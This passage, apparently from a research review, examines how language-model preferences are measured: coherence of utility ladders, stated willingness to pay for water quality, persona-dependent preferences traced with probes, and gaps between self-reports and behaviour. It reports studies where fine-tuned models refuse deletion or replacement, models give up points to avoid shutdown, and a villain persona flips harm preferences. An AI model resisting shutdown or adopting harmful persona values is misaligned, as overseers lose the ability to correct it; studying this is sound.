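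When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with GPT-5.5 about which was better 97.3% of the time. This removes much of the worry about using GPT-5.5 as the judge. It also means a failure can be a contradiction among a model's own preferences. For example, a model might prefer step 7 to step 6, step 6 to the alligator, and the alligator to step 7.

A dip is such a cycle only if the win rate falls from above 50% to below it, which reverses the preference. If it falls from 95% to 90%, the model still prefers both steps to the alligator. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows such a fall, because an outcome with a higher average utility can win less often if its utility also varies more. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model can sometimes pick the worse of two investment portfolios without violating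 monotonicity, as long as it picks the better one more often.

### How much of the failure could be noise

A coherent model could easily fail the strict test by chance. With 20 independent trials per step, a win rate near one half has a standard error of 11 percentage points, while neighbouring steps in the passing example differ by only 10 to 15 points. A model whose true win rates matched the passing example would produce a correctly ordered curve only about 40% of the time. Neighbouring steps are more likely to come out in the wrong order when their true win rates are closer. If both are 50%, this happens 44% of the time. With three such steps in a row, the order breaks 76% of the time.

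Ajayi and colleagues define a check for this that resamples the answers at each step and counts how often the new curves stay in order. They do not report its results. Its cut-off looks too strict, because they would take a figure below one half as a sign of real disorder, and even their passing example would fail.

Sampling noise probably mattered less than these figures suggest. At temperature zero the models mostly gave the same answer each time, and Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates were usually close to 0 or 100%. If a model never chooses the ladder's outcome up to step 3 and always chooses it from step 4, there is no noise to put its win rates out of order.

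Sensitivity to wording is a more likely explanation. Each step changes the text as well as the outcome, and plain paraphrases reversed about one decision in six in the small models that Hwang and colleagues tested. Suppose a model's preference switches only once, between steps 3 and 4, but quirks of wording reverse the result at one step in ten. Its curves would stay in order about 60% of the time, which is almost exactly the average score. This estimate is rough because close choices are easier to reverse than lopsided ones. The researchers could test the explanation by writing several paraphrases of each step and averaging the results. If the averaged curves rose steadily, that would show that the models' preferences move in the right direction but are not invariant to wording.

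Ajayi and colleagues also report less strict measures, which suggest that the models respond to the steps. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explains 93% of the variation in win rates. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which looks for an upward trend across ordered groups, is significant for 77.2% of curves. They also fitted an equation to 80% of the results for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's outcome and one in which it didn't, the equation assigned that choice a higher probability in the first trial 92% of the time. With the steps shuffled, it did so 66% of the time.

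### Flat curves, reasoning and size

The name "strict" is slightly misleading, because a curve passes if it stays flat. A model that always picked the first option would produce a flat curve at 50% and score 100%. The test therefore loses part of the benefit of predicting a direction, which was to expose models that ignore the question.

Counting flat curves as passes affects the comparison between models. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest strict score but the smallest share of curves with a rising trend, 58.0%, so at least 22% of its curves must have passed without a significant rise. A flat curve is often reasonable, because a model might prefer something far more important to ten minutes of happiness, however intense the happiness is. But a flat curve provides no evidence that the model responds to intensity. A better score would count only curves that never fall and that rise somewhere.

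The results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show how far the two measures can diverge:

| GPT-5.4 version | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Rising trend, no reasoning | Rising trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Reasoning raised the strict score and lowered the share of rising curves at every size. Perhaps it made the models more decisive, which would produce more flat curves and fewer small dips. However, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's strict score fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

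Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not grow with scale, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found with their own tests that it does. GPT-5.4 mini scores higher than the standard GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scores 60.0%, slightly above the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Flat curves can't explain this result, because the larger versions of GPT-5.4 have fewer rising curves, and flatness should, if anything, have raised their scores.

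Two of the paper's other comparisons are weaker. The base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no training as an assistant, scored only 10.1%. But the researchers scored it from the probabilities it assigned to the answers. A drop from 0.61 to 0.60 can break the order under that method, but it wouldn't show up in 20 identical letter answers. The researchers also suggest that models are least coherent on topics where their training text disagrees, such as religion and personal freedom, but the religion category contains only one ladder and the personal freedom category only three.

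Models order the steps almost perfectly when they see two together, but much less well when each is compared with an alligator. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) suggests a possible explanation. Marks and Vollberg asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums of money, and described the ratings with a power law in which the strength of the feeling is proportional to the amount raised to an exponent. When nine models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the amount raises the rating by only 15%. When two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so doubling the amount nearly doubled the rating. In the main test of the ladder experiment, the models never saw two steps together. Adjacent steps may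 have seemed nearly equal to them, in which case small differences in wording could have changed the order.

### A referendum on water quality

Economists who put a value on clean rivers have no market price to check their results against. They use stated-preference surveys, which ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, and they have developed ways to judge the answers without knowing the true value. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies these methods to language models. The most useful is the test of theoretical validity, which requires answers to change as economic theory predicts. The test of criterion validity, which compares stated values with real payments, has no direct counterpart for models because they don't make payments.

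Alexander and Kling used a survey that Vossler, Dolph and colleagues (2023) had given to households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins for *Valuing improvements in the ecological integrity of local and regional waters*. They told six models from Anthropic and OpenAI that they were advising a four-person household, let them reason, and asked them to vote Yes or No. They combined three levels of improvement with three regions, ten annual taxes from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes. Each model voted ten times on each combination, for a total of 16,200 votes. They defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes.

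They then tested three predictions:

- Demand: the share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises.
- Scope: a policy that delivers more should be worth at least as much. A stricter minimum standard for water quality includes everything a looser one does, and the full region contains the household's own watershed and much more. A distant watershed of the same size should be worth less than the household's own.
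- Income: a richer household should be willing to pay at least as much.

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the demand test. At an income of $75,000, it voted yes in all 600 trials on the two smaller regions, including those where the policy cost $3,000 a year for five years. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price when the policy covered a distant watershed, but voted yes at almost any price when it covered the household's own. Only the two newest models had clear demand curves, with yes votes falling to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra at the highest tax.

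Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of Yes and No, so a bias towards "yes" could have produced the flat curves. A fixed bias can't fully explain the results for Sonnet 4.5, which did respond to price for the distant watershed.

The demand test has to come first, because a model that always says yes has no measurable willingness to pay. Comparisons in which both values are above $3,000 are not scored, so such a model can't fail them. This avoids the weakness of the ladder score, which counts a flat curve as a success.

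The two newest models passed every scope and income comparison that could be scored. These are estimates from a curve fitted to the votes, in dollars a year, for an improvement of one level at an income of $75,000:

| | Own watershed | Distant watershed | Full region |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 316 | 165 | 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |
| GPT-4o | 3,156 | 936 | 2,524 |

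GPT-4o assigns a lower value to the full region than to the watershed within it, though the difference is just short of statistical significance. Under the simpler scoring rule, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake in five of eight comparisons. People's average value for the full region is also slightly lower than for their own watershed, but the gap is within the margin of error. Vossler and colleagues found that extending a policy beyond the home watershed added no value for households.

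Some of the passes are stronger evidence than others. Across all the models, the distant watershed was worth less in all 33 comparisons that could be scored, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The two newest models passed all three comparisons between the full region and the home watershed at the lowest income, but a respondent with random valuations would do so about one time in eight. Willingness to pay did not fall as income rose in any of 69 comparisons, but many values for the richest household were above the highest tax.

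### Coherent answers and correct ones

Alexander and Kling found that Sonnet 5's valuations across all nine policies averaged about four times the human means, and Terra's about six times. The relative values were closer to the human pattern. People would pay roughly twice as much for their own watershed as for a distant one, and Sonnet 5's ratio was about two and a half. A household that followed either model's advice could therefore vote for policies at several times the price people typically accept, even though the advice was coherent.

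Income also had too strong an effect. A 10% rise in income raised the newest models' valuations by roughly 10–22%, while in studies of people the figure is usually well below 10%. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass all the tests by following a simple rule, such as answering with a fixed share of income, discounted for distance. That rule would produce a rise of exactly 10%, the bottom of the models' range, so some of their answers may have come from such a rule. The models may also have learned the expected results from economics papers in their training text.

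The form of the question also affected the size of the answers. In an earlier round, the researchers asked the four older models for the highest tax the household should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 for a household with an income of $100,000, but when asked to vote, it said yes to $3,000 for a poorer one. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure.

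*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested magnitudes more strictly. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a user wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel. If the user would pay at most $300 for one room and $220 for another, and both cost $200, the first room's price could rise by $80 before the user stopped preferring it. The researchers asked the models for the maximum prices and for the price change in separate prompts. The answers disagreed significantly in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but favoured clearly opposite offers in only 2–13%. Even recent models, then, are much more consistent about which offer a user prefers than about by how much. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found a similar pattern in choices between hotel rooms.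 Larger models were mostly economically coherent, but their estimated willingness to pay varied widely when the question was paraphrased.

### Whose preferences the tests measure

Alexander and Kling made the model an adviser so that failures would be easier to interpret. A person who pays less for a policy that delivers more may simply have unusual preferences, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake. However, the adviser role also limits what success can show about the model's own values. Sonnet 5 could pass every test because it has learned how households weigh money against clean water, without valuing either itself.

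*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) varied the intensity of consequences for the model itself. Eight models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or reduced computing power, with a strength from 0 to 10. In the sixth, picking 2 brought free time instead. Strength had a significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence. Only five met the paper's standard for a coherent trade-off, which required a large enough effect and a change that was either steady or a single abrupt shift, and 26 showed no trade-off. When the penalty was deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point at any strength above zero, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only from about the middle of the scale.

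The flat responses, which Mikaelson and colleagues regard as a lack of detectable preference structure, could also come from coherent preferences. A model that wanted points and did not mind being shut down would pick 3 at every strength. Offering the model equal points for two numbers, only one of which led to shutdown, would reveal any dislike of shutdown too weak to outweigh a point.

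## Whether a value must survive a change of persona

A paragraph of instructions can reverse a language model's preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. Without a persona, the tasks it ranked lowest included advising on bribery and on false health claims. When they told it that it was Damien Kross, a man who takes pleasure in cruelty, one of its lowest-ranked tasks was naming three types of renewable energy. If the first ranking shows that Gemma dislikes helping with bribery, it is unclear what the second shows, and whether it describes Gemma or Kross.

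### Three possible owners

The values could belong to the trained network, whose parameters produce every character, to the default assistant, or to the character active in one conversation. In the last case, Kross would have values of his own while he is active.

Which changes a value must survive depends on whether it belongs to the network, the default assistant or the active character. If it belongs to the network, every persona is another testing condition, and the value has to survive all of them. If it belongs to the default assistant, Kross is a different respondent whose answers are irrelevant, and the value has to survive only changes that leave the assistant in place. Gilg and colleagues made one such change by adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt, and the new utilities correlated at 0.975 with the originals on a sample of 200 tasks. If the value belongs to the active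 character, it has to last as long as that character does, and other characters' answers don't count against it.

These invented figures show how often three models choose an honest reply over a profitable lie:

| | No persona | No persona, reworded | Villain | Villain, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| Model B | 90% | 88% | 10% | 12% |
| Model C | 90% | 60% | 10% | 45% |

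Model A passes all three tests. Model B fails if honesty has to belong to the network, but its default assistant is reliably honest and its villain is reliably dishonest. Model C fails every test because rewording a question is enough to change both characters' answers.

Model A's scores do not by themselves show that the network is honest, because a model too weak to follow the villain instruction would get the same scores. A researcher would also need to see that Model A can play the villain in other respects, such as by adopting his voice and ambitions, and still refuses to lie.

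An auditor may need to test other personas regardless of what the value is attributed to. A company can deploy a model as a character it designed, and its customers will deal with that character. Model B's dishonesty when playing a villain matters to them even if it is no evidence about the default assistant.

### What the philosophical accounts imply

A library can hold books praising honesty and books praising fraud without valuing either. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that language models are similar, transmitting what people wrote without having beliefs or desires. Their main objection concerns new names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts about them. It described the life of "Marion Starlight", which closely matches Robespierre's. If the name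 refers to Robespierre, that meaning can't have come from earlier text, and on a standard theory of names, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. This is some evidence that GPT-4 had an intention, though it doesn't settle whether the intention belonged to the network or to the character in that conversation.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that interpretationism could explain such cases. On this theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation predicts accurately, applies in many circumstances and is easy to use. Atomic physics might in principle predict that a friend will buy coffee, but it is much easier to predict this from her desire for coffee. The theory allows for some inconsistency, since people make speech errors and still have beliefs. But if a model's answers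 were radically inconsistent on every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that it had no beliefs.

For an interpretationist, then, a value that disappears under instruction is a problem to the extent that attributing it leads to wrong predictions. The claim that Gemma dislikes helping with bribery fails as soon as someone assigns it the role of Kross, whereas the equally simple claim that the default assistant dislikes helping with bribery doesn't fail in this way. Adding "unless told to be someone who likes it" would save the first claim, but then most of the content of the preference would come from the instruction rather than the network.

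Under interpretationism, however, an assigned character can have values as well as the default assistant, if it is coherent enough. Rozen and colleagues found in 2024 that when they assigned a model a value to hold, its answers about other values fell into a human-like pattern, so an assigned character can meet this standard.

Other philosophers also want evidence from inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider five conditions on internal representations. The representations should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, but add that beliefs and desires also require robust dispositions to act. They find the evidence that models have such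 dispositions inconclusive.

The causal condition matters most here. One example is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. A probe of the network's internal activity identified what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7%. But the probe might have computed the board from the moves by itself. To rule this out, researchers alter the internal activity and check whether the network's next move changes to match.

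When an instruction stops a model from showing a value, this approach distinguishes three cases that can produce the same behaviour. The internal representation of the value may disappear. It may remain but stop affecting behaviour, as when someone keeps an opinion to themselves. Or the network may keep using the same representation of what is good but apply it to different things.

The role-play account, which Shanahan and colleagues put forward in 2023, explains more simply why a value might disappear when the persona changes. The value belonged to a character the model is no longer playing. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) say that on this account a model can play many characters. They note that the account could be taken to mean that nobody has the values, because the network is very unlike an agent and the characters are too short-lived. They think this underrates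 the default assistant, which developers design to have stable values and which the model plays without being asked.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, where "quasi-" leaves open whether these are real mental states. He ties each quasi-agent to the thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware, so a value can be missing from another conversation without causing a problem for his view. A value that vanishes halfway through a conversation is more awkward, because the thread is the same before and after. Chalmers could reply that the quasi-agent changed its mind, as people do. But according to Beckmann and Butlin, he also wants an interlocutor to have coherent apparent desires. A sudden switch to Kross would make those desires less coherent.

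Beckmann and Butlin defend three candidates for the owner of a model's mental states, if it has any. The first is the model as it runs in a single conversation. The second is the persona combined with the conversation. The third, the persona combined with the model, comes closest to treating the default assistant as a single owner across conversations.

Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about conversations in which a service switches models partway through. Chalmers holds that the user is still talking to the same quasi-agent. Beckmann and Butlin think one mind has replaced another, because the new model has to rebuild its internal states from the transcript. For example, when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", researchers found the word "rabbit" represented in its activity before it began the line. A replacement model would see only the words written so far and might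 settle on "habit". If the values expressed in the conversation changed after a switch, Chalmers would have to say that the respondent's values had changed, while Beckmann and Butlin could say that there was a new respondent.

### One measure of preference for seven characters

Gilg and colleagues examined the network's internal activations while it played different characters. They estimated each task's utility from the default assistant's choices and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes in *Utility Engineering*. On tasks left out of training, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

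The researchers then applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's activity as it played six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and Kross. The probe's scores had a correlation of +0.243 with Kross's preferences. If the probe detected only how much the assistant would like a task, the correlation should have been about −0.146, the same as between the assistant's preferences and Kross's. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the other characters. In all 42 pairings of one character's probe with another character, the probe's scores matched the second character's preferences better than the similarity of the two characters' preferences would predict.

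This suggests that the characters only partly share a way of representing their preferences. With a correlation of 0.243, the assistant's probe accounts for only about 6% of the variance in Kross's preferences. Across all 42 pairings, the average correlation was about 0.44, which corresponds to 19% of the variance.

A second experiment used 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers inserted a response that fulfilled the request into the conversation and read the probe's score at the end. For the assistant, harmful responses scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones, while for Kross they scored 1.15 points higher. A comparison probe that used only a separate model's encoding of the text scored harmful responses lower in both cases, so the words in the conversation probably don't explain the reversal. In Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

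To test whether the probe's direction influences choices, Gilg and colleagues boosted it in the model's activations for one task and reduced it for the other. Across six personas, this raised the chance of choosing the boosted task from about 5% to 95%. It worked even when the boosted task was harmless, the alternative was harmful, and the persona was Kross. This counts against the suggestion that the direction merely measures obedience to the persona instruction, because obedience would have pushed Kross towards harm. The same intervention had no comparable effect on Qwen.

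The results for Gemma fit a network that keeps the same representation of what is good across characters but applies it to different things. That representation is not enough to count as a value of the network, because only the character determines which things are represented as good. Similarly, if honest and dishonest people use the same brain region to register what they want, it doesn't follow that they share a value.

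Probe errors provide good evidence, at least in Gemma, against the view that a single agent, the assistant, lies behind every persona. If it did, a probe trained on one character and tested on another should make errors that lean towards the assistant's preferences. The errors leaned mainly towards the preferences of the character used to train the probe. After allowing for that, they resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's. However, this test could miss a hidden agent whose preferences resembled none of the seven characters', or one that had no influence on the choices.

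Training a persona into a model's parameters may have a deeper effect than prompting. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe had almost no correlation with the sadist's preferences (−0.10), and the sadist's probe had almost none with the assistant's (+0.05). The comparison with prompted characters comes from Gemma, however, so the difference could be due to the model rather than to fine-tuning. When the researchers tested characters that others had fine-tuned into a small Llama model, the probe did transfer.

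### Preferences that depend on what "I" means

A persona instruction specifies who is speaking, but a model may also have a default idea of what it is. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned versions of five open-weight models, each to describe itself as one of five things: its weights (the file of trained parameters), the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model is and what would end it. A second model screened the dialogues to remove any wish, intention or value judgment.

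Hao and Ho then described a proposal to end one of these five things, such as deleting every copy of the weights, and asked whether the model approved. In another scenario, a maintainer wanted to shut down the model's current deployment and hand the work to an identical copy or to an unrelated model. These are the averages over the five models:

| What the model learned to identify with | Change in how often it refused to let that thing end (percentage points) | Accepted replacement by an identical copy | Accepted replacement by an unrelated model |
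|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no added training) | – | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 | 84% | 13% |

The models that identified with their weights became much less willing to have the weights deleted, but mostly accepted a shutdown if the same weights survived elsewhere. Those that identified with the running process rejected both, because the process would end either way. Refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons when the proposal would end something a model had not learned to identify with, so the training did not make the models resist change in general.

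A single value could explain most of this table. Every version may value its own continuation to the same degree, and training may have changed only its belief about what would count as continuing. On the view that values should change only with reasons, the different answers would then be proper responses to different beliefs. But this wouldn't explain why the trained versions also became more willing to approve copies of an unrelated system (13–29%, compared with 0% before). A model that has learned to call itself a weight file may also be working out what a character who talks that way would choose. All the choices were hypothetical, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

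A test that threatens "you" with deletion is hard to interpret without knowing what the model takes "you" to refer to. In Mikaelson and colleagues' game, Claude Opus 4.1 gave up a point to avoid deletion. A model that identified with its model family or its goal might have kept the point, even if it cared just as much about its own survival.

A persona prompt leaves the network's parameters unchanged, so the network is the same respondent before and after. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so anyone who identifies the owner of the values with the network has to say that the result is a new respondent, or at least an altered one. Hao and Ho's results therefore show how little text it takes to produce a network with different preferences, not that one network's values are unstable under instruction.

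### An actor's life off stage

Being able to express the opposite of a value doesn't show that a respondent lacks it. An actress can play a poisoner convincingly without wanting to poison anyone. Similarly, a model that will take any side on request may still have values.

But we credit the actress with values because of what she does when she isn't acting. She treats her family decently, she has turned down parts she found repugnant, and she would stop the play if the cup contained real poison. If we saw only her performances, we would have no grounds for saying what she valued. The comparison therefore rebuts an argument that a model lacks values, but it gives us no reason to think the model has them.

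If a model has values of its own, apart from those of the characters it plays, the default assistant is the obvious candidate for their owner. The assistant is also a character that the developer wrote and trained the model to play, but people get many of their values from others too, so this origin alone doesn't rule it out. The assistant's consistency is a better guide. If it owns the values, they should recur across tasks when nobody has asked for another character, and Trhlik and colleagues found that finer preferences often don't.

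Researchers could test whether a value survives a role by asking a model to play a villain who sends threats and giving it a tool for sending email. In one version they would tell the model that the recipients are fictional, and in the other that they are real. A model that wrote the threat in both versions but sent it only to the fictional recipients would show a value that the role had not removed. The experiment works only if the model believes what it is told. Researchers would also have to define carefully what counts as pretending, because working malware does the same damage even if its author was playing a role.

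Researchers could test which roles a model chooses by including roles among the tasks in a forced-choice experiment. A default assistant that consistently avoided roles that cause real harm, but agreed to play fictional murderers, would resemble the actress who turns down a part. Researchers could also end the role halfway through a conversation and repeat the original questions. The role would look like a performance if model B's honesty rose from 10% back to about 90% as soon as the villain role ended, but if it rose only to 40%, the instruction would have changed more than the role the model was playing.

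Researchers could use probes to look for an objection that the role conceals. An actress whose character longs to poison a rival presumably still disapproves of poisoning. But when Gemma played Kross, the probe's scores for harmful responses rose above those for harmless ones. This is only slight evidence against private reservations in Gemma. An actress also has to keep track of what her character wants, and a probe trained to predict choices might detect that and miss her reservations.

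The view that values belong to the default assistant, like the view that they belong to a model in a context, risks being compatible with any result. Its defenders could attribute every failure to another character, so they need evidence of which character is present that doesn't depend on the value in question.

Internal activity may help show whether a model is still acting as the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average activity for each. The roles differed mainly along one axis, with characters close to the default assistant, such as a teacher or a librarian, at one end and characters such as a ghost or a demon at the other. This axis was much the same in all three models. A researcher could decide in advance how far along it a model may move and still count as the assistant. If the model stopped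 being honest while its activity stayed within that range, the researcher would attribute the failure to the assistant rather than to another persona.

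## Whether different measures agree, and whether words match deeds

A value score that stays the same under repetition, rewording and translation may still reflect a consistent response bias, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high is off by the same amount every morning. The only way to find out is to measure the value by a method that doesn't have the same bias.

Agreement between two questionnaires is the weakest form of convergent validity for a value such as honesty. Agreement between a questionnaire and choices in dilemmas is better evidence. A score provides even better evidence if it predicts what a model does when nobody has mentioned honesty.

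Perfect agreement is too much to ask, because noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and a behavioural test has a reliability of 0.4, their expected correlation is at most √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, even if both measure exactly the same thing.

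People's words and deeds don't match very well either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours at more than about 0.20. Intentions to do a specific thing correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, which leaves more than three quarters of the variance in behaviour unexplained. A model whose questionnaire answers predict its behaviour imperfectly may be no worse than a person in this respect.

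### Questionnaires, reference letters and housing advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared three questionnaires with ordinary tasks in 17 models:

| Construct | Questionnaire | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Writing reference letters for men and women |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users |
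| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Giving advice on moral dilemmas |

Most models were about as consistent as a sample of 150 people when answering rephrased items. Reversing the order of the answer options sharply reduced consistency, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test.

The questionnaires agreed with each other roughly as theory predicts. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection) correlated with respect for authority at 0.43, and hostile sexism correlated with concern for fairness at −0.37. But with 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test, and none of these does. All three questionnaires also use rating scales, so part of the agreement could come from the shared method.

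Questionnaire scores did not predict how models behaved on the tasks. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score, yet its letters for women were full of words such as "warm" and "generous", which can hurt a job candidate. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but gave white users better neighbourhoods by a wider margin.

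Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items, such as one claiming that women are too easily offended, trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. That is plausible, but the tasks are also imperfect measures of the constructs. A model could call women warm because it has learned how people write such letters, and a larger model may know more about which neighbourhoods are rich. The study can't separate these explanations because it used only one task for each construct. Auditors have less need to separate them, since the letters and the housing advice can do harm whatever the cause.

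### Self-descriptions and observed behaviour

Tests written for people might fail on language models because they ask about the wrong things. That explanation doesn't apply to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, whose items concern things that models do. Contreras found five factors in the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models' scores barely changed between runs.

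To see how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary requests that invited the relevant behaviour without requiring it, and collected five responses per model to each, or 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three language models acting as judges rated all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
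|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

Guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests, shows most clearly that models' self-reports can differ from how people rate them. Human raters saw stable differences between models, and their ratings were reliable enough to allow a correlation of nearly 0.8 with self-report, but the actual correlation was slightly negative. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

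Verbosity was the partial exception. People also describe themselves most accurately on traits that are easy for others to see and carry little praise or blame, and verbosity fits that description better than caution does. Even so, self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. With 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, but the confidence interval for their average has an upper bound of 0.18, which rules out even moderate agreement overall.

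The result also depended on the choice of judge. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who had used only model judges would have reported good convergent validity. Even within the questionnaire, direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders.

One possible explanation is that models describe their own habits accurately but apply different standards for "tends to". A model rating the statement that it tends to add disclaimers has no information about how often other models add them. Different standards would give the models different intercepts in the straight-line equation and weaken the correlation between models.

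Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, avoid this problem by comparing each model with itself. They ran nine behavioural tests on 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning. In a test of sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each academic subject, across many subjects, and asked the model to predict those rates. A model with some self-knowledge should at least predict which subjects it gives way in most often, whatever standard it uses.

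| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

The last two rows are an important control. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's conduct better than its own answers did, so the correlation of 0.24 between words and deeds is little evidence of self-knowledge. It probably reflects general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Anyone who reports that a model's stated values predict its conduct should therefore check that they predict it better than another model's stated values do.

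Asking about "you" did lower the models' estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points, compared with the same question about a generic agent. But models don't always describe themselves as better than they behave. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 points between models' questionnaire profiles and their behaviour in scenarios. The largest gap was for acting rashly when upset, and the models often reported more of this than they showed. The behavioural profiles were highly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.933 between two halves of the scenarios, so noise in the behaviour can't explain the gap.

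### More specific questions

In people, a question about a specific act predicts that act better than a question about character does. Kocielnik and colleagues tried this on 11 models. They replaced items about being a cautious sort of person with items about, for instance, intending to turn over cards carefully in the game that followed. They also varied whether the questions and the task came in the same conversation:

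| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence that matches accuracy) | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average for the first three tasks in a single conversation was 0.40, about as high as in people. Big Five items predicted almost nothing under the same conditions, so some of the earlier failures came from questions that were too broad.

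The second column is the better test of a value, because in a single conversation the model's earlier answers are part of its input. Moving the questionnaire to a separate conversation eliminated the correlation for sycophancy. The models still described themselves in much the same way but behaved differently without the questionnaire, which had apparently been influencing the behaviour it was meant to predict. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation across conversations.

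For honesty, stated attitude and conduct agreed well, with a correlation of 0.53. The researchers calculated each correlation within one model, over about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. The result therefore shows that a model's stated attitude and conduct shift together when the settings change, but not that a model with a higher honesty score is more honest than other models.

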